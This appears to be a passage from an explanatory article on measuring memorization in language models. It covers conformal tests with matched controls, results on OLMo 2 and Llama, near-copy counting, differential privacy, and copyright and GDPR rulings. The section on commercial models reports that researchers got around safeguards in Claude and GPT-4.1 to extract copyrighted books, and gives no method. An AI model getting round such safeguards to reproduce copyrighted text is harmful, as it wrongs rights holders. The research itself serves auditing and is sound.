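$$q(s\mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell}q(s_t\mid p,s_{<t})$$

One pass of the model over a passage gives the probability of each token, so an auditor can calculate the passage's probability even when it is far too small to observe by sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues assumed a common decoding method that samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a passage scores zero if any of its tokens ranks below the top 40.

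A high score alone doesn't show that a model memorized a text. An earlier method searched for an artificial prompt that makes a model produce a given text, and counted the text as memorized if the prompt was shorter than the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran a slightly relaxed version of this method on Llama 2 13B. It succeeded with a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky remark, but this method can't show it.

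The unseen texts, or controls, must match the candidates in source, format and length and go through the same procedure. Any trick that makes text easier to produce, whether or not the model was trained on it, then raises the scores of both groups. Unseen text is hard to find because even an article published after training may quote older material.

### A p-value from unseen texts

The test ranks a candidate among *N* controls and calculates a conformal *p*-value:

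$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as }s}{N+1}$$

Suppose an auditor has 19 controls and a candidate whose suffix has a probability of one in a million. If one control scores higher and the other 18 lower, the *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. If all 19 score lower, it is 1/20, or 0.05.

The reasoning requires no assumptions about the model. If the candidate were also unseen, and the auditor had chosen it in the same way as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first 5% of the time. An auditor who claims memorization only when the candidate ranks first therefore makes a false claim about an unseen text at most 5% of the time.

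With 19 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls. This rate is an average over possible sets of controls, so the rate for a particular set can differ. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate is between 0.03% and 0.21% for 95% of sets.

The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so an auditor who tests 5,000 unseen texts at a 0.1% false-positive rate should expect about five false claims of memorization. The test limits only false positives, so the model may still have memorized a text that fails it, in a way that this prompt does not reveal.

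### Ten tokens or fifty

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data end, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The model continued each 50-token prompt by greedy decoding.

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from unseen passages | Ratio |
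|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The model reproduced unseen 10-token suffixes about a quarter as often as those from its training data. A study that tested only training passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorized. The ratio for 50-token suffixes is an overestimate because it comes from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

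Exact probabilities give a finer comparison than a yes-or-no match. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix counts as memorized only if its probability is above 0.95, or an average of 0.995 per token. For a 50-token suffix, the threshold is 0.0000089, or an average of 0.79 per token. After subtracting the expected false positives, the researchers found memorization in 1.06% of the passages with short suffixes and 2.64% of those with long ones. Long suffixes provide better evidence of memorization, even though they are harder to reproduce. The 2.64% is more than three times the share that greedy decoding reproduced exactly.

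### Thresholds for whole books

A copyright dispute usually concerns one book, not a random sample. To address this case, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author. They scored overlapping 50-token suffixes throughout both books and used the highest score in the later book as the threshold.

They first removed older material from the later books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the model's training data. After this, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. The table shows how much of each book passed its threshold, and how much passed a threshold 100,000 times higher.

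| Book | Share memorized | Share at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one suffix passed, so there was effectively no evidence of memorization.

At 3 bits per token, a typical 50-token passage has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵, so even the lowest threshold is far above the usual probability of ordinary text. For the same length, a probability of 10⁻²⁷ corresponds to an average of 0.29 per token, which is high for prose the model hasn't seen.

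Sampling would never produce text at these thresholds, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use the term "extractable memorization" only for text that passes the comparison and that someone could generate within a realistic number of attempts.

The book thresholds lack the guarantee of the Wikipedia test. Neighbouring suffixes share most of their words, so they are not independent controls, and each threshold is the maximum from one book. A different later novel might have given a higher threshold, though the small drop at the stricter threshold suggests that this would not change the results much. Some authors have no later books. For Sherlock Holmes, an auditor would have to use other mysteries, which makes the comparison looser.

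### Counting near-copies

An exact-match test misses a passage that the model reproduces with one changed comma. Adding up the probabilities of all near-copies is impossible in practice, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 requires about 100,000 samples.

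In March 2026, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found a cheaper method, based on a procedure called beam search:

1. Extend the prefix by each of the 40 likeliest next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations and extend each of them in the same way.
3. Repeat until the continuations have 50 tokens, which leaves up to 800 candidates with known probabilities.
4. Add up the probabilities of those that differ from the real suffix by no more than a set number of token edits, such as five.

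The total is a lower bound because the search may miss some near-copies but counts only real ones. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For the *Great Gatsby* passage in the first section, the exact wording had a probability of 0.143, and the exact wording and two close versions had a combined probability of 0.358.

The method raised the share of Wikipedia sequences that OLMo 2 32B would produce at least once in a thousand attempts from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some sequences went from an exact-match probability of zero to more than 0.85. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that counting near-copies raised the share of *The Da Vinci Code* extractable within 100,000 queries from 12.3% to 18.7%.

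Looser matching also makes coincidental matches more likely, so the controls need the same allowance for edits. The method depends on near-copies of memorized text being among the most probable continuations, but it requires no explanation of why they are.

### Books from commercial models

Commercial services often show users only the text a model generates, without the token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such services in August and September 2025. They measured the share of a book that appeared in the output in long, nearly exact stretches. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

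| Model | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so its result reveals little about how much of the rest of the book is stored in its weights.

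*Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily. They tried eleven books still under copyright, and most attempts yielded 10% or less of the book. Claude produced nearly all of two copyrighted books and two in the public domain. These amounts may not apply to models released since.

Coincidence is an implausible explanation for outputs this long, even without controls. An outside auditor could still run the matched comparison on shorter outputs by requesting continuations of texts from before and after the training cutoff, scoring each as a match or not, and counting the matches.

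### Completing text removed from the training data

The hardest condition to meet is that the model has not seen the controls in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, showed why with a small OLMo 2 model. They searched for documents whose first 25 tokens led a partly trained version to reproduce the next 25 exactly. They then removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed 74.4% of them.

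Many of the documents the first model completed were software licences and website boilerplate. A licence with a different year or company name doesn't count as an exact occurrence, so the new model could still learn the wording from these variants. Some other sequences may have been predictable anyway. The 74.4% applies only to text that an earlier model had memorized, so it doesn't mean that models complete most unseen text. The suffixes were also only half the usual length.

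Ken Ziyu Liu and others designed the original version of this experiment and used such completions to argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. Morris and colleagues used such completions to make the same argument. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates of training data from the texts it treated as unseen. They count a text as part of the training data if a close variant was there, so completing it may reflect memorization.

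Completing a licence can show that a model has memorized its wording, but not that the model trained on a particular copy. This matters when someone removes a document from a dataset and expects the model to lose it. In a key-value memory, variants with similar openings and the same ending would strengthen the same continuation, so removing only the exact copies would leave much of the stored text in place.

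### Membership inference

Membership inference asks only whether a text was in the training set, not whether anyone can extract it. A simple version calculates the model's loss on each text and labels the texts with the lowest losses as training data. Morris and colleagues modelled its success with a formula of the form

$$\text{score}=\frac12\Big(1+c_1\,\sigma\big(c_2(C/D+c_3)\big)\Big)$$

where *C* is the model's capacity in bits, *D* is the number of training examples, and *σ* is a function that rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. They fitted the three constants to small models. The score is close to 1 when the model has many bits of capacity for each example, and falls towards 0.5, which is no better than guessing, as the dataset grows.

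For a large modern model, this means the test should fail on an average training passage. An auditor could easily misread such a failure as proof that the model has memorized nothing, although the formula describes only the average passage.

The conformal test is also a form of membership inference, since passing it implies that the text, or something very close to it, was in the training data. It avoids the problem with averages because it supports a conclusion only about texts with unusually high scores and leaves the rest undecided.

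### Differential privacy

An audit looks for leaks after training. Differential privacy limits them in advance by restricting how much any one example can affect the finished model. A randomized training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* mean stronger privacy.

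For example, suppose that *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0, and that a model trained without a customer's record would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the customer's account number in some planned series of queries. Adding the record to the training data could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. The bound covers any prompt or decoding method, because these only use the model after training, and any mechanism of storage or retrieval.

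Developers usually achieve this by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the total. In terms of associative memory, they cap the signal from each text and deliberately add crosstalk. The noise makes the model less accurate, and the method can't provide a guarantee for a model that was trained without it.

Repetition weakens the protection quickly. If a text appears in *n* examples, the probability of a leak can be multiplied by up to *e* to the power *nε*. With *ε* = 1, that limit is about 2.7 for one copy but 485 million for 20 copies, which is too high to protect the text. Huang and colleagues found that nearly all the passages Pythia 6.9B had memorized appeared about 20 times or more. A developer can treat all copies of a text, or all of one person's records, as a single example, but has to find them first.

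### What a theory of retrieval could add

Audits would benefit most from a bound on what they miss. The conformal test doesn't provide one, and sampling a model for longer only shows what else it will produce. Capacity theory puts an upper limit on how much text a model can store, but the limit is too high to rule out any particular document. Differential privacy is the only existing method that bounds the leakage of each text, and it doesn't use a theory of retrieval.

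A list of texts to check would also help, because an auditor can't test every passage in trillions of tokens. Developers can already make such a list before fine-tuning a model by ranking texts on perplexity, copy counts and similar measurements. An outside auditor without the training data can't do this. A retrieval theory could help by identifying prompts that lead to stored text the auditor doesn't already know, but researchers have not yet shown that any such theory can do this reliably.

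The remaining possibility is to look for evidence inside the model. In GPT-2 and Pythia, attention is somewhat sharper on memorized text, and researchers have trained classifiers to recognize memorized text from attention maps. None of these signals has a calibrated false-positive rate. Researchers could calibrate them with the reasoning behind the conformal test, which works for any score if the auditor fixes the procedure in advance and applies it equally to candidates and controls. For instance, an auditor could score each text by attention entropy and rank it among matched unseen texts.

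A fair test of retrieval theory's value to an audit would be whether attention entropy identifies memorized texts that suffix probability misses when both have the same false-positive rate. The best candidates are texts that a model has stored but no longer produces, such as the books that reappeared after fine-tuning. If attention entropy identified only the same texts, or fewer, it would add nothing, since suffix probability is easier to calculate.

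### Does a model contain a copy?

Copyright liability also depends on what a model has stored. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that if the weights contain a copy of a book, creating the model and downloading it to another computer are both acts of copying, even if nobody ever asks for the text. An exception such as fair use may still apply. If the model contains only information that lets it assemble the text in response to certain prompts, the output may infringe copyright, but the model itself probably doesn't.

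In November 2025, two courts disagreed about whether AI models contain copies of their training data. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, and that both the stored lyrics and the chatbot's output were copies. The judges compared the lyrics with the output and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They were making an informal version of the matched comparison, but they relied on their sense of what is predictable instead of using controls.

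In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The judge accepted that training on the photographs had changed the model's weights, but found that the finished model did not store the photographs. Diffusion models can reproduce only some of their training images, so evidence about particular works might lead to a different finding.

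Both decisions have been appealed. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in late 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de. On that day the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs, but that judgment was not yet final.

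Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) described whether the AI stores the songs as a central question in the Suno case, and the court decided that it does. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges heard research on extraction and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but keep an image or recording recognizable. That comparison concerns how much of a work survives in the model, not how the model retrieves it. Neither the Munich court nor the High Court appears to have relied on an associative-memory theory of retrieval.

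A court may not always need to decide what the weights contain, because liability for a response depends on what the system produces. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports advice to the EU's top court that Google may be liable for copyright infringement when its Gemini chatbot reproduces protected text.

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper think that, under current law, courts will most likely take a functional approach and find a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the relevant lawsuits.) Under such a rule, the 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama has memorized would matter less than the share someone could extract in a realistic number of attempts, so the number a court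 considered realistic could decide a case.

The quality of the measurements already matters in practice. Cooper criticized the fine-tuning study on recovered books after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using it as evidence.

### When a model counts as anonymous

European privacy law raises a similar question about personal data, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised them in Opinion 28/2024 not to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Regulators should judge each case separately. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of obtaining someone's data from it, whether directly or through queries, must be insignificant, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

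This standard concerns the chance of extraction, so a developer doesn't have to explain how the model stores data. But meeting it is harder than proving a copyright claim, because a developer has to show that nobody's data are likely to come out, while a claimant needs to find only one work in the model. Failed extraction attempts are useful evidence, but they can't rule out that an untried prompt would succeed. Differential privacy with a small *ε* would bound the chance of extraction if it treated all of a person's records as one example. A retrieval theory would have to provide a comparable bound to support a claim of anonymity, and no current theory does.
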